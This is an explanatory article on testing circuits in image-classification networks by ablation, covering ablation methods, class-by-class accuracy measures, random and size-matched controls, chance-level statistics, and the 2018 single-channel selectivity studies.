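# Testing what circuits do in image-recognition networks by removing them

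## What a circuit in an image network is and what removing it tests

Ablation means switching off part of a trained neural network, without retraining it, to find out what the network can no longer do. Researchers often apply it to image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return one label from a fixed list, such as "minivan" or "tabby". They pick a small set of components that seems to compute something specific, switch it off, and run the network again on many photographs. If the network can no longer recognise minivans but still recognises cats, the components played some part in recognising minivans, though it is harder to say exactly what part.

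Physiologists reasoned this way long before computers existed. In the 1820s, Pierre Flourens cut away parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and recorded which abilities they lost. Neurologists later drew similar inferences from patients with brain injuries. In 1974, Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into the field by analogy with surgery like Flourens's.

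### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network transforms these grids layer by layer. Each layer holds a collection of filters, and a filter is a small block of weights, typically 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions wide and as deep as the number of incoming grids. The filter slides across the image. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative (this last step goes by the name of ReLU). Out comes a new grid, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. That grid is a channel. In symbols, the activation of channel *k* at position *p* is

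a_k(p) = max(0, b_k + Σ_j Σ_d w_kj(d) · a_j(p + d))

where *j* runs over the channels of the layer below, *d* over the positions inside the filter's window, *w* stands for the weights and *b* for the constant. Papers also call a channel a neuron, a unit or a filter.

The next layer applies its own filters to these channels, so it responds to combinations of the patterns they detect. Early channels respond to edges and curves, and later ones respond to things like floppy ears or wheels. VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, has 13 convolutional layers, the last with 512 channels, followed by three layers that combine the channels into scores.

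The network's final layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Lowering one class's logit raises the probabilities of the other classes if their logits stay the same. For example, if a photograph gives "sports car" a logit of 9 and "convertible" a logit of 8, "sports car" is about 2.7 times as probable. If removing some channels lowers the "sports car" logit to 7.5 while the "convertible" logit stays at 8, the answer changes to "convertible", even though most of the evidence for a sports car is still there.

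Researchers can sometimes calculate the effect of removing a channel in the last convolutional layer without running an experiment. InceptionV1, a Google network also known as GoogLeNet, averages each of its final channels over the image and computes every logit as a weighted sum of those averages, so removing a channel subtracts a known amount from each logit. When a channel is removed from an earlier layer, the change passes through later filters and their ReLUs, which may amplify, cancel or discard it, so the practical way to find the effect is to run the network.

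### Classes and concepts

Most of the classes in this literature come from two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and Places365. The commonly used version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Most of these classes are objects and animals, and over a hundred are dog breeds. Places365 has 365 classes of scene, including "ski resort", "runway" and "hangar".

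A class is a label that the network can output. A concept is any visual property that people can name, such as "snow", "wheel" or "striped". Some concepts are also classes, as "tabby" is in ImageNet. Most are not, but a network can learn them anyway. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found channels that respond to particular objects in networks trained only to name scenes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found the same in a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They used a separate segmentation program to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appeared in test images, then measured how well those regions overlapped with the regions where each channel was most active. In the last convolutional layer, they found channels that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials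 and 8 colours. One channel matched "airplane", which is not a Places365 class. A simple threshold on that channel distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, with 85.6% accuracy (guessing would give 50%).

Such channels form because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors on all the classes, and a channel that responds to wheels helps with cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. Learning a separate wheel channel for each class would use up channels for no gain. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of white fur, which a network had learned from both white wolves and Samoyed dogs. *Net2Vec* (2018) describes a channel in an older network, AlexNet, that seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals and so helps represent sheep, horses and cows.

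Several classes can share a circuit, so removing it should affect all of them. If a set of channels computes "wheel", removing it should make the network worse at recognising every class of wheeled vehicle. The network may still recognise all of them to some degree, since a minivan is recognisable without visible wheels. If the removal harmed only the "minivan" class, that would suggest the channels do something closer to the final decision about minivans than to detecting wheels.

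### The car circuit in InceptionV1

The modern use of "circuit" for parts of an image network comes from *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features, often single channels, and the weights that connect them. One of their examples is a car detector in InceptionV1. A channel in a middle layer, mixed4c, responds to cars. Its largest weights from the layer below, mixed4b, come from three channels that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe this circuit in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, where an automatic search recovered the same four channels.

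The weights also specify positions. Each connection between two channels is a small grid of numbers. The window channel excites the car channel through the upper part of its grid, and the wheel channel does so through the lower part of its own, so the car channel becomes active where windows appear above wheels. If this reading is right, an upside-down car should excite it much less.

In the next layer, InceptionV1 no longer has a pure car channel. It spreads the car signal over a number of channels that mainly respond to dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. They suggest that this saves channels because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so later layers can usually distinguish which of the two a shared channel represents. Silencing one of these channels to study cars may well therefore damage the recognition of dogs.

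Some of the evidence that the car circuit detects cars comes from pictures. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen channel. For the car channel, the result looks like parts of a car. Researchers also collect the real photographs that activate the channel most. Olah and colleagues argue that visualisation establishes a causal link, because everything in the finished picture is there to make the channel fire. They are right that the pixels activate the channel, but visualisation doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on it.

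A visualisation of a channel is weaker evidence of what the channel detects than it looks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a small add-on for InceptionV1 that completely separates a channel's visualisation from its response to photographs. The add-on contains a classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from synthetic visualisations and routes the signal accordingly, so a channel can respond to feathers in every real photograph and yet produce a visualisation of a donut. Falsifying all the last layer's visualisations in this way reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

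Nobody tampers with ordinary networks like that, so Geirhos and colleagues also ran a check on the unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised the channels of the last layer, each of which stands for one class, fed the pictures back into the network, and compared the activations with those from real photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a visualisation of a class resembled those from real photographs of that class about as little as activations from photographs of different classes resemble one another. The check covers last-layer visualisations only, and it does not show that the picture of the car channel misleads, but it supports their advice to use visualisations for forming hypotheses and to confirm them some other way. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, have since developed a method that yields more legible pictures with fewer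 artefacts, though these pictures still show only what excites a channel.

The rest of the evidence comes from the weights, which partly determine how one channel affects another. But a large weight contributes nothing when the channel it comes from is inactive, and many small weights can together have more effect than a large one. The weights into the car channel also don't determine how later layers use its output. Rajaram and colleagues ran into this problem when they cut the channels with the largest weights from a version of InceptionV1 that they had retrained on composite images. The effect on accuracy was negligible, much like that of cutting channels at random.

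### Ablation as an intervention

Olah and colleagues proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. Ablation is the crudest edit of this kind. The experimenter sets the activations of the chosen channels to zero, or to another value such as their average, leaves everything else unchanged, and compares the network's answers before and after.

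The car channel is active when the network answers "minivan", but a channel that responds to asphalt probably is too, because minivans stand on roads. Watching the two channels will not reveal which of them the answer depends on, but silencing each in turn may. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung is associations (does A go with B?), the second is interventions (does changing A change B?), and the third is counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. A visualisation or a correlation gives only first-rung evidence about whether the network uses a channel, while ablation gives second-rung evidence.

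The experimenter has some advantages over Flourens. The lesion is exact and reversible, so the same network can process the same photograph with and without it. But the method shares a problem with brain surgery. The layers after the lesion receive a combination of activations that may never have occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from that unfamiliar input rather than from the missing information.

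### Necessity and sufficiency

An ablation experiment can remove either the circuit or everything else in the network. The first tests whether the circuit is necessary for a behaviour, and the second tests whether it is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives the usual definitions: a component is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

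Bau and colleagues tested both for the scene class "ski resort". They ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they removed the top 20 together, accuracy on ski resorts against everything else fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. So the 20 channels are necessary, as a group, for recognising ski resorts.

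To test sufficiency, Bau and colleagues did the reverse and silenced the other 492 channels. The network still told ski resorts from other scenes with 77.7% accuracy, though its accuracy over all classes was only 2.1%. This shows that the 20 channels are sufficient for recognizing ski resorts only within this layer, because the 12 convolutional layers below still supplied them with edges, textures and shapes, and the layers above were also intact.

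Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. If two channels both respond to wheels and either would do, each is sufficient for the wheel signal but not necessary, so removing only one will have no visible effect. An early channel that responds to vertical edges might be necessary for recognising ski resorts, but it might also be necessary for recognising anything else, and it could not identify a scene alone. This is why the result for the other 364 classes matters as much as the drop on the target. Recent work still pairs the two tests. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, removing 2% of channels greatly reduced accuracy on the spider class "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected, while keeping only the selected channels left a network that could accurately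 classify only the targeted class.

A less disruptive way to test whether a circuit is necessary and whether it is sufficient, common in research on language models, is to copy activations from one input's run into another's. With images, the experimenter runs the network on a photograph with a car and on one without. Copying the circuit's activations from the carless photograph into the run on the car photograph tests whether the circuit is necessary, and copying them the other way tests whether it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to the technique, warns that the two directions are not symmetric.

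### Response, use and exclusive location

Calling a circuit a "wheel circuit" or a "car circuit" can conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the circuit responds to the concept, meaning that its activations are high when the concept is in the photograph and low otherwise. The second is that the network uses the circuit, so its answers depend on those activations. The third and strongest claim is that no other part of the network encodes the concept.

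Showing the network enough photographs can more or less settle what a circuit responds to. The airplane channel, for example, clearly responds to airplanes. But Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access, so even a perfect airplane detector might not affect the network's answers. Ablation, or removing the circuit, tests whether the network uses it. If the answers change, they depended on the circuit, at least for those photographs and that way of removing it.

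Inferences from removing a circuit tend to go too far when they claim that a behaviour is located only in that circuit. Joshi and colleagues describe the result of ablating a circuit as an intervention effect, "not yet a unique localisation". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work on small networks in which several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour. That work used toy tasks simple enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. If the same thing happens in large image networks, finding one circuit that works is no evidence that there are no others.

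A large drop in accuracy after removing a circuit also does not show that a concept resides only in that circuit. Suppose that silencing the car channel in mixed4c made InceptionV1 fail on every minivan. The window and wheel channels in mixed4b would be as active as before, so much of the information about the car would still be present one layer earlier, with its main route to the output cut. To show that the concept resides only in the removed circuit, an experimenter would have to search the rest of the network and fail to find it.

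## How the loss is measured class by class

To test whether a network needs a circuit to recognize a class, experimenters compare the network's accuracy on that class with the circuit intact and with it removed. The strength of this evidence depends on which photographs were used to choose the circuit's channels, what replaces their activations, and how much accuracy would fall after removing equally many channels elsewhere in the network.

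### One test from start to finish

Suppose researchers believe that 20 channels in a late layer compute "wheel". They first divide their labelled photographs into a selection set and a test set. On the selection set they rank the channels, perhaps by how much removing each one alone lowers accuracy on wheeled vehicles. Ranking by an attribution score takes less computation. The score estimates a channel's contribution to a logit without removing the channel, often by multiplying its activation by the gradient (the rate at which the logit changes with that activation). They take the top 20, write down which classes should lose accuracy, such as "minivan" and "cab", and keep the list fixed from then on.

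The selection set can be very small. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked channels using a single photograph of a Birman cat with its tail marked, then applied the ranking, without changing it, to every test photograph of a Birman. Removing the highest-ranked channels first gave a different accuracy curve from removing the lowest-ranked first, so the ranking held for other Birmans too.

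Next, the experimenter runs every test photograph through the intact network, records its answers and logits, and runs the same photographs again with the 20 channels off. The experimenter compares the two runs for every class, including those with no wheels, and repeats the second run with control sets of channels off instead. A dry run with nothing removed is also useful. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, passed images through their whole apparatus this way and confirmed that every prediction stayed the same.

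### Ways of switching a channel off

Zero ablation sets a_k(p) = 0 at every position *p*. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this by setting the filter's weights and constant to zero, so the ReLU outputs max(0, 0) = 0. Many later networks have batch normalisation between the filter and the ReLU, which rescales and shifts each channel. In these networks, a filter of zeros can still produce a nonzero constant, so it is safer to set the activation itself to zero.

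Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over *N* reference photographs and the *P* positions in each:

a_k(p) = ā_k, where ā_k = (1/NP) Σ_i Σ_q a_k(q; x_i)

Kousar and Zia took their averages from 256 photographs. A variant computes a separate average for each position, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for positions in a text. In an image network, these separate averages would preserve a sky channel's usual activity near the top of the image.

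Zero ablation removes a channel's entire output, including the average level that the later weights adjusted to during training. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only the variation across photographs and positions. The two are nearly the same for a channel that is inactive almost everywhere, because its average is close to zero.

Resample ablation replaces the channel's activations with those it had on another photograph, drawn at random. The channel really produces these values, but they carry evidence about the wrong picture. For example, a wheel channel may receive its response to the wheels of a lorry. Resampling also changes the activations more than mean ablation does. If a channel's activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square change is σ under mean ablation, √2·σ under resample ablation and √(σ² + μ²) under zero ablation. The choice of method can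 therefore change the result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found it much harder to isolate a circuit in a language model when everything outside the circuit took resampled values than when it took averages.

Replacement activations can also come from a matched photograph. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used copies of ImageNet pictures in which software had cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. Swapping in activations from such a copy removes the evidence for the object but keeps the evidence for its surroundings, so it cannot detect a dependence on the surroundings. Gao and colleagues had the same problem with text. When both members of a pair contained the same variable name, copying activations between them missed the part of the circuit that handled the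 name.

All these operations affect everything downstream of the channel. An experimenter who wants to interrupt only one route can cut a connection instead. Let m_kj be 1 if the connection from channel *j* to channel *k* stays and 0 if it goes, and let x̃ be the photograph that supplies the replacement. Then

a_k(p) = max(0, b_k + Σ_j Σ_d w_kj(d) · [m_kj · a_j(p + d; x) + (1 − m_kj) · a_j(p + d; x̃)])

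Using zeros instead of the values from x̃ is equivalent to deleting the weights w_kj. Cutting the connection from a window channel to a car channel still lets the window channel help the network recognize houses, whereas removing the window channel harms recognition of both cars and houses. Żukowska and colleagues apply the same idea to vision transformers, networks that pass information between patches of an image without convolution.

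Removing units and removing connections can give very different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the two methods in language models by keeping a circuit and zeroing the rest. In models with 410 million parameters or more, accuracy was 35 to 90% when the circuit's units kept all their outgoing connections, and at most 0.5% when only the selected connections were kept. An accuracy figure for a circuit therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the experimenter removed units or connections.

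### Drops, ratios and gaps

Let A_c be the share of class *c*'s test photographs that the intact network labels correctly, and A_c(−S) the share after removing the set of channels *S*. The class accuracy drop is

D_c = A_c − A_c(−S)

When each of the *C* classes has the same number of photographs, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, (1/C) Σ_c D_c. The maximum class accuracy drop is the largest D_c. Zhou and colleagues introduced it because the average hides damage to single classes. If removing a channel reduced accuracy on one ImageNet class to zero and left the other classes unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

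Some papers report the ratio R_c = A_c(−S) / A_c, the share of the original accuracy that remains, instead of the difference. To measure how selective the damage is, the experimenter subtracts the average D_c over the off-target classes from the average D_c over the target classes. The numbers below are invented, with "minivan" and "cab" as the targets.

| Class | Before | After | Drop (points) | Ratio |
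|---|---|---|---|---|
| minivan | 80% | 48% | 32 | 0.60 |
| cab | 70% | 56% | 14 | 0.80 |
| goldfish | 90% | 90% | 0 | 1.00 |
| tabby | 60% | 62% | −2 | 1.03 |

The overall drop is 11 points, the maximum is 32, and the gap is 23 − (−1) = 24. A negative drop is a gain in accuracy. If the intact network mistakes some convertibles for sports cars, damaging its recognition of sports cars will raise accuracy on "convertible". Such gains can cancel losses in the off-target average, so it helps to look at the full list of classes as well.

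Ratios make classes of different difficulty comparable, since a drop in accuracy from 80% to 40% and one from 30% to 15% both give 0.5. They are unreliable for classes that the network rarely recognises even before the removal, because 10% accuracy on 50 photographs is only five correct answers.

The gap in accuracy between target and off-target classes also depends on how many channels the experimenter removes. Removing too few harms neither group, and removing too many destroys accuracy on both. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* avoids picking one number by removing a growing percentage of ResNet-50's channels and plotting the accuracy ratio for each group. It then divides the area between the two curves by the area under the off-target curve. A large result means that accuracy fell early on the target classes while it held up on the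 others.

### What logits add

Accuracy changes only when the highest logit changes hands. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore also measured the margin, the logit of the true class *y* minus the highest logit among the others:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{c≠y} f_c(x)

The answer is correct as long as the margin is positive. In the earlier example, "sports car" led "convertible" by 1, so losing 1.5 changed the answer. With a margin of 6, the same loss would not have changed it. A class whose photographs start with wide margins can therefore lose most of its evidence with no drop in accuracy. Accuracy may fall sharply after a small change if most of the photographs are borderline cases.

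The true-class logit can also mislead when used alone. If a removal lowers all 1,000 logits by 3, the true-class logit falls but the probabilities stay the same. The margin also stays the same under such a shift, but it depends on confidence, since halving every logit halves the margin without changing the order of the classes. To separate changes in confidence from changes in order, Kousar and Zia recorded the rank of the true class among all the logits. In MambaVision, a family of networks in which convolutional layers feed into two other kinds of processing block, some of their removals lowered accuracy while raising the average probability of the true class. Judged only by probabilities, the removed parts would have seemed harmful.

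### Controls

The simplest control is a random set of the same size. It should match the circuit layer by layer, because 20 channels are nearly a third of a layer of 64 and a small part of a layer of 512, and because early channels tend to serve more classes. One random set is not enough, since some will do damage by luck. With many, the experimenter can compute an empirical p-value:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as much damage) / (1 + number of random sets)

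*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) shows how widely the effects of removing random channels can vary. In an image-denoising network, removing 140 selected channels reduced the internal response to a visual illusion by 43.8%. Across 500 random sets of 140 channels from the same layer, the average reduction was 4.7%, but 95% of the sets produced changes between a 21.4% increase and a 28.2% reduction. The p-value was 0.008. Comparing against a single random set could easily have made the contrast look much stronger or weaker.

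Beating random sets can be too easy, however. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) measured how quickly the network regains confidence as an image's most important pixels reappear, and found that removing random sets of matching size left this score at about 99.5% of its original value on average. One reason may be that a circuit's channels are usually strongly active on the target photographs, while many random channels are close to zero there, so zeroing them changes almost nothing.

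Equally active channels make a fairer comparison. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes one way to find equally active components in a language model, which is to add components in random order until the vector of total activation to be removed is as long as the circuit's, within a set tolerance. In a convolutional network, the experimenter could similarly pick channels from the same layers with similar average activation on the target class. Activation needs to be compared on that class because a channel may be very active on dogs but inactive on minivans.

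Kousar and Zia compare removal with a control disturbance of exactly the same size. Mean ablation changes each channel of a block's output by some number, and the control adds the same numbers at the same place but assigns them to the wrong channels. In the smallest MambaVision, removing the block that looked most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁸, and the shuffled disturbance lowered it by 1.29. The removal did harm accuracy, but an equally large disturbance with none of the block's information did just as much harm. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, however, some removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions did.

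These experiments removed whole blocks rather than small groups of channels, and the exact sizes of the effects may not carry over to plain convolutional networks. The shuffle also needs care in those networks, because activations after a ReLU are never negative and a shuffled disturbance can make them negative. Using real channels of equal activity avoids this problem.

A third comparison uses the complement, meaning the channels outside the circuit. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) removed equal numbers of channels in each condition and measured the average logit over 100 ImageNet photographs. In ResNet-50, it fell from 17.17 to 6.41 when they removed channels from inside the circuit, to 16.12 when they removed channels from outside it, and to 15.66 when they removed channels at random. Random removal probably did slightly more harm than removing the complement's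 channels because random sets can include members of the circuit. These averages don't measure how many answers changed, or whether the logits of competing classes fell as much.

The last control asks whether channels are the right things to remove at all. At one position in the image, a layer with *n* channels produces *n* numbers, which specify a point in an *n*-dimensional space. Each channel is one axis of that space, and removing it flattens the space along that axis. An experimenter can just as well flatten it along a random direction. If **u** is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new activations are

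a′ = a − (u · a) u

Removing a random direction from a layer changes many channels slightly instead of removing one entirely. Zhou and colleagues did this by applying a random rotation to the layer, zeroing one coordinate and rotating back. They found that removing single channels affected particular classes more than removing random directions did.

### How large a drop chance can produce

ImageNet's validation set, the usual source of test photographs, has 50 per class. Suppose a removal has no real tendency to harm a certain class but disturbs the network enough to flip 4% of its answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. Score each photograph +1 if a right answer becomes wrong (probability 0.02), −1 if a wrong answer becomes right (0.02), and 0 otherwise. The average score is zero and its variance is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The measured drop is the mean of 50 such scores,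 so its standard deviation is

√(0.04 / 50) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

Using the same photographs before and after the removal already reduces the noise in the measured change. With two different sets of 50 photographs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard deviation of the change would be √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 9 percentage points.

A standard deviation of 2.8 points is tolerable for one class named in advance, but it becomes a problem when the experimenter looks through 1,000 classes and reports the largest drop. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 9.2 points. An exact calculation is slightly more accurate, because each class has only 50 photographs and measured drops therefore move in steps of 2 points. By that calculation, an unaffected class has a 0.15% chance of losing at least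 five more correct answers than it gains, which is a drop of 10 points or more. Among 1,000 unaffected classes, one or two should therefore show a drop that large, and the largest drop averages 10 points.

Scanning channels as well as classes makes the largest chance drop bigger. With 512 channels and 1,000 classes there are 512,000 measured drops, and if they were independent, the largest would be about 16 points by chance alone. Using more photographs per class reduces these chance drops. Places365 has 200 validation images per class, which halves the spread to 1.4 points and lowers the largest of 365 chance drops to about 4 points.

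Choosing classes on one set of images and measuring their drops on another removes the bias that comes from picking the largest drop. If a class's 10-point drop on the selection images was due to chance alone, its expected drop on new images is zero, give or take 2.8 points. If the true drop is 6 points, the new images will give 6 on average. The same holds for channels chosen because their removal did the most damage. Splitting ImageNet's 50 validation images per class in half would raise the spread to 4 points, so it is better to choose on the training images, of which there are roughly 1,200 per class, and keep all 50 for the score. The network is unusually accurate on its training images, which may make the choice of channels slightly worse but does not inflate the result.

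Published experiments do not always use separate images for choosing channels and for testing the effect of removing them. Zhou and colleagues built groups of channels by repeatedly adding the one whose removal most reduced a class's accuracy, and they describe no separate images for scoring the finished group. The chosen groups could therefore partly reflect quirks of particular photographs, while the random groups could not, so the measured difference between them is probably somewhat too large. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* used the same validation images to find its groups of channels and to test them. The risk is smaller there because the search relied on contributions to logits, not on which answers became wrong after a removal.

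Fresh images don't help if the experimenter searches them again for the worst class. Kousar and Zia compare each removal with the intact network using McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that flipped and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly. If a class with 50 photographs loses five right answers and gains none, a drop of 10 points, then p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even for a class named beforehand. For a search over many results they use Holm's correction, which with 1,000 classes would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/1,000. A class would then have to lose 16 right answers and gain none, a drop of 32 points. Naming ten vehicle classes in advance and pooling their 500 photographs cuts the spread of the average drop to 0.9 points, so an average loss of 3 points across them would stand out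 clearly.

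## Experiments that remove one channel at a time

A single channel is the smallest part of a layer that an experimenter can remove. In 2018, two research groups removed channels one by one from similar networks and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One concluded that channels with a strong preference for a single class matter no more than others, and the other that the recognition of particular classes depends on them. Their measurements are compatible, because the first group measured the effect of each removal on all classes together, while the second also measured the effect on each class separately. Their disagreement is much of the reason experimenters now report losses class by class.

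### Selective channels and overall performance

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked why some networks only memorise their training images while others also do well on new ones. They trained some networks on shuffled labels, which can only be learned by memorising, and found that these networks lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones as more units were removed. Networks that do well on new images therefore seem to depend less on individual units. The group then asked whether these networks still depend on selective units, such as "cat neurons" that respond to cats and little else.

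To measure selectivity, they averaged a channel's activation over all positions in an image and then over all the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these class averages and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A channel that is equally active for every class scores 0, and a channel that is active for only one class scores 1.

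Doubling all of a channel's activations doesn't change its index, so an almost silent channel can score close to 1 even though removing it would do next to nothing. When there are many classes, a channel for one class, such as a breed of dog, can also have nearly the same index as a channel for twenty, such as one for wheels. Suppose a channel's average activation is 8 on one ImageNet class and 1 on the other 999. Its index is 7/9, or 0.78. If the average is 8 on twenty classes and 1 on the other 980, μ_rest rises only to 1.13 and the index is still 0.75.

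Morcos and colleagues computed the index for a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on tiny photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set each unit's output to zero in turn and recorded how much the loss, the error measure that training reduces, rose over the whole test set. They used zero because replacing the output with its average did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, which is surprising, since the average is usually the smaller change.

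They then compared the ranking of units by selectivity with the ranking by damage, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree and −1 if one reverses the other. For the digits it was 0.095, meaning almost no relation. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The results were similar for mutual information, a measure that can also be high for channels that carry information about several classes.

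Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying networks through such units, or through images optimised to excite them, could be misleading. They noted that they had tested only selectivity for classes, and that the results might differ for simpler features. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018), a summary for the general public, Morcos and Barrett wrote more bluntly that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

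Part of the negative correlation may come from pooling the layers. In all three networks, removing early units did more damage than removing late ones, and in the two convolutional networks early channels were also less selective. Suppose two early channels have selectivity indices of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 2.0 and 2.2 points, while two late channels have indices of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers it by 0.5 and 0.7. In each layer the more selective channel matters more, but over all four channels, higher selectivity goes with smaller losses. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found it in fully connected networks, where selectivity was a poor predictor of importance across the whole network but was positively related to it within single layers. The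 paradox can't explain all of the negative correlation, because when Morcos and colleagues computed it layer by layer, they found most of the negative relation in the early layers and no relation in the later ones.

The effect of removing class-selective channels seems to depend on their depth in the network. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed channels from ten trained copies of ResNet-50, either in random order or starting with the most selective. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle blocks, while removing the most selective channels first did more damage in the last block.

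### The bed channel

Zhou and colleagues replied to Morcos within months. They removed single channels from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and also found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but they recorded the accuracy on every class as well. In an AlexNet trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, one channel in the last convolutional layer, conv5, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15.

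Both facts hold because overall accuracy is an average over many classes. Zhou and colleagues tested on 200 photographs per class, or 73,000 in all, so a drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of 146 correct answers. "Youth hostel" lost 46 of these and "bedroom" 30. The other 363 classes together lost about 70, roughly one photograph for every five classes. In points, the sum is

(23 + 15 + 35) / 365 = 0.2

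where 35 is the sum of the drops over those 363 classes, or about 0.1 points each. (The published accuracies are rounded, so the true total could be anywhere from about 73 to 219 photographs.)

Some later summaries explain the small drop in overall accuracy differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, say that gains in some classes offset losses in others. Zhou and colleagues did see slight gains in a few classes, but these aren't needed to explain the small drop from removing the bed channel. Its two worst class losses come to 0.10 points when averaged over 365 classes.

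Other channels gave similar results. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also harmed "fountain" and "hot spring". In an AlexNet for ImageNet, removing a channel that responded to trade signs on a white background did the most harm to "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". These are different kinds of objects, but all of them often have lettering on a pale surface, so the losses fit the images that activate the channel better than any category of object.

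For more than half of the conv5 channels in the scene network, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Chance is unlikely to explain drops this large. Even if a removal flipped a tenth of all answers at random, the largest drop among the 365 classes would typically be between 6 and 7 points with 200 photographs per class.

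*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, finds such losses unconvincing, because removing a unit lowers accuracy on the affected classes by only about 8% on average and the 50% case is an extreme. This is a fair point about single channels, since a network that loses 15 points on bedrooms must have other ways of recognising them. But the losses add up as more channels are removed. Zhou and colleagues built up their groups greedily, always adding the channel whose removal hurt the class most. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on a class by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made almost no difference. Since the network started from an average of 50.6%, it was right about a tenth of the time or less after ten removals. The true losses are probably somewhat smaller,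 because there were apparently no separate test photographs.

### What predicts the loss

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the comparison with selectivity. Like Morcos, they found that removing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less. However, removing these channels caused a larger maximum class accuracy drop. This would be expected if a selective channel is active in few photographs but decisive in many of those, while an unselective channel contributes a little in almost all photographs.

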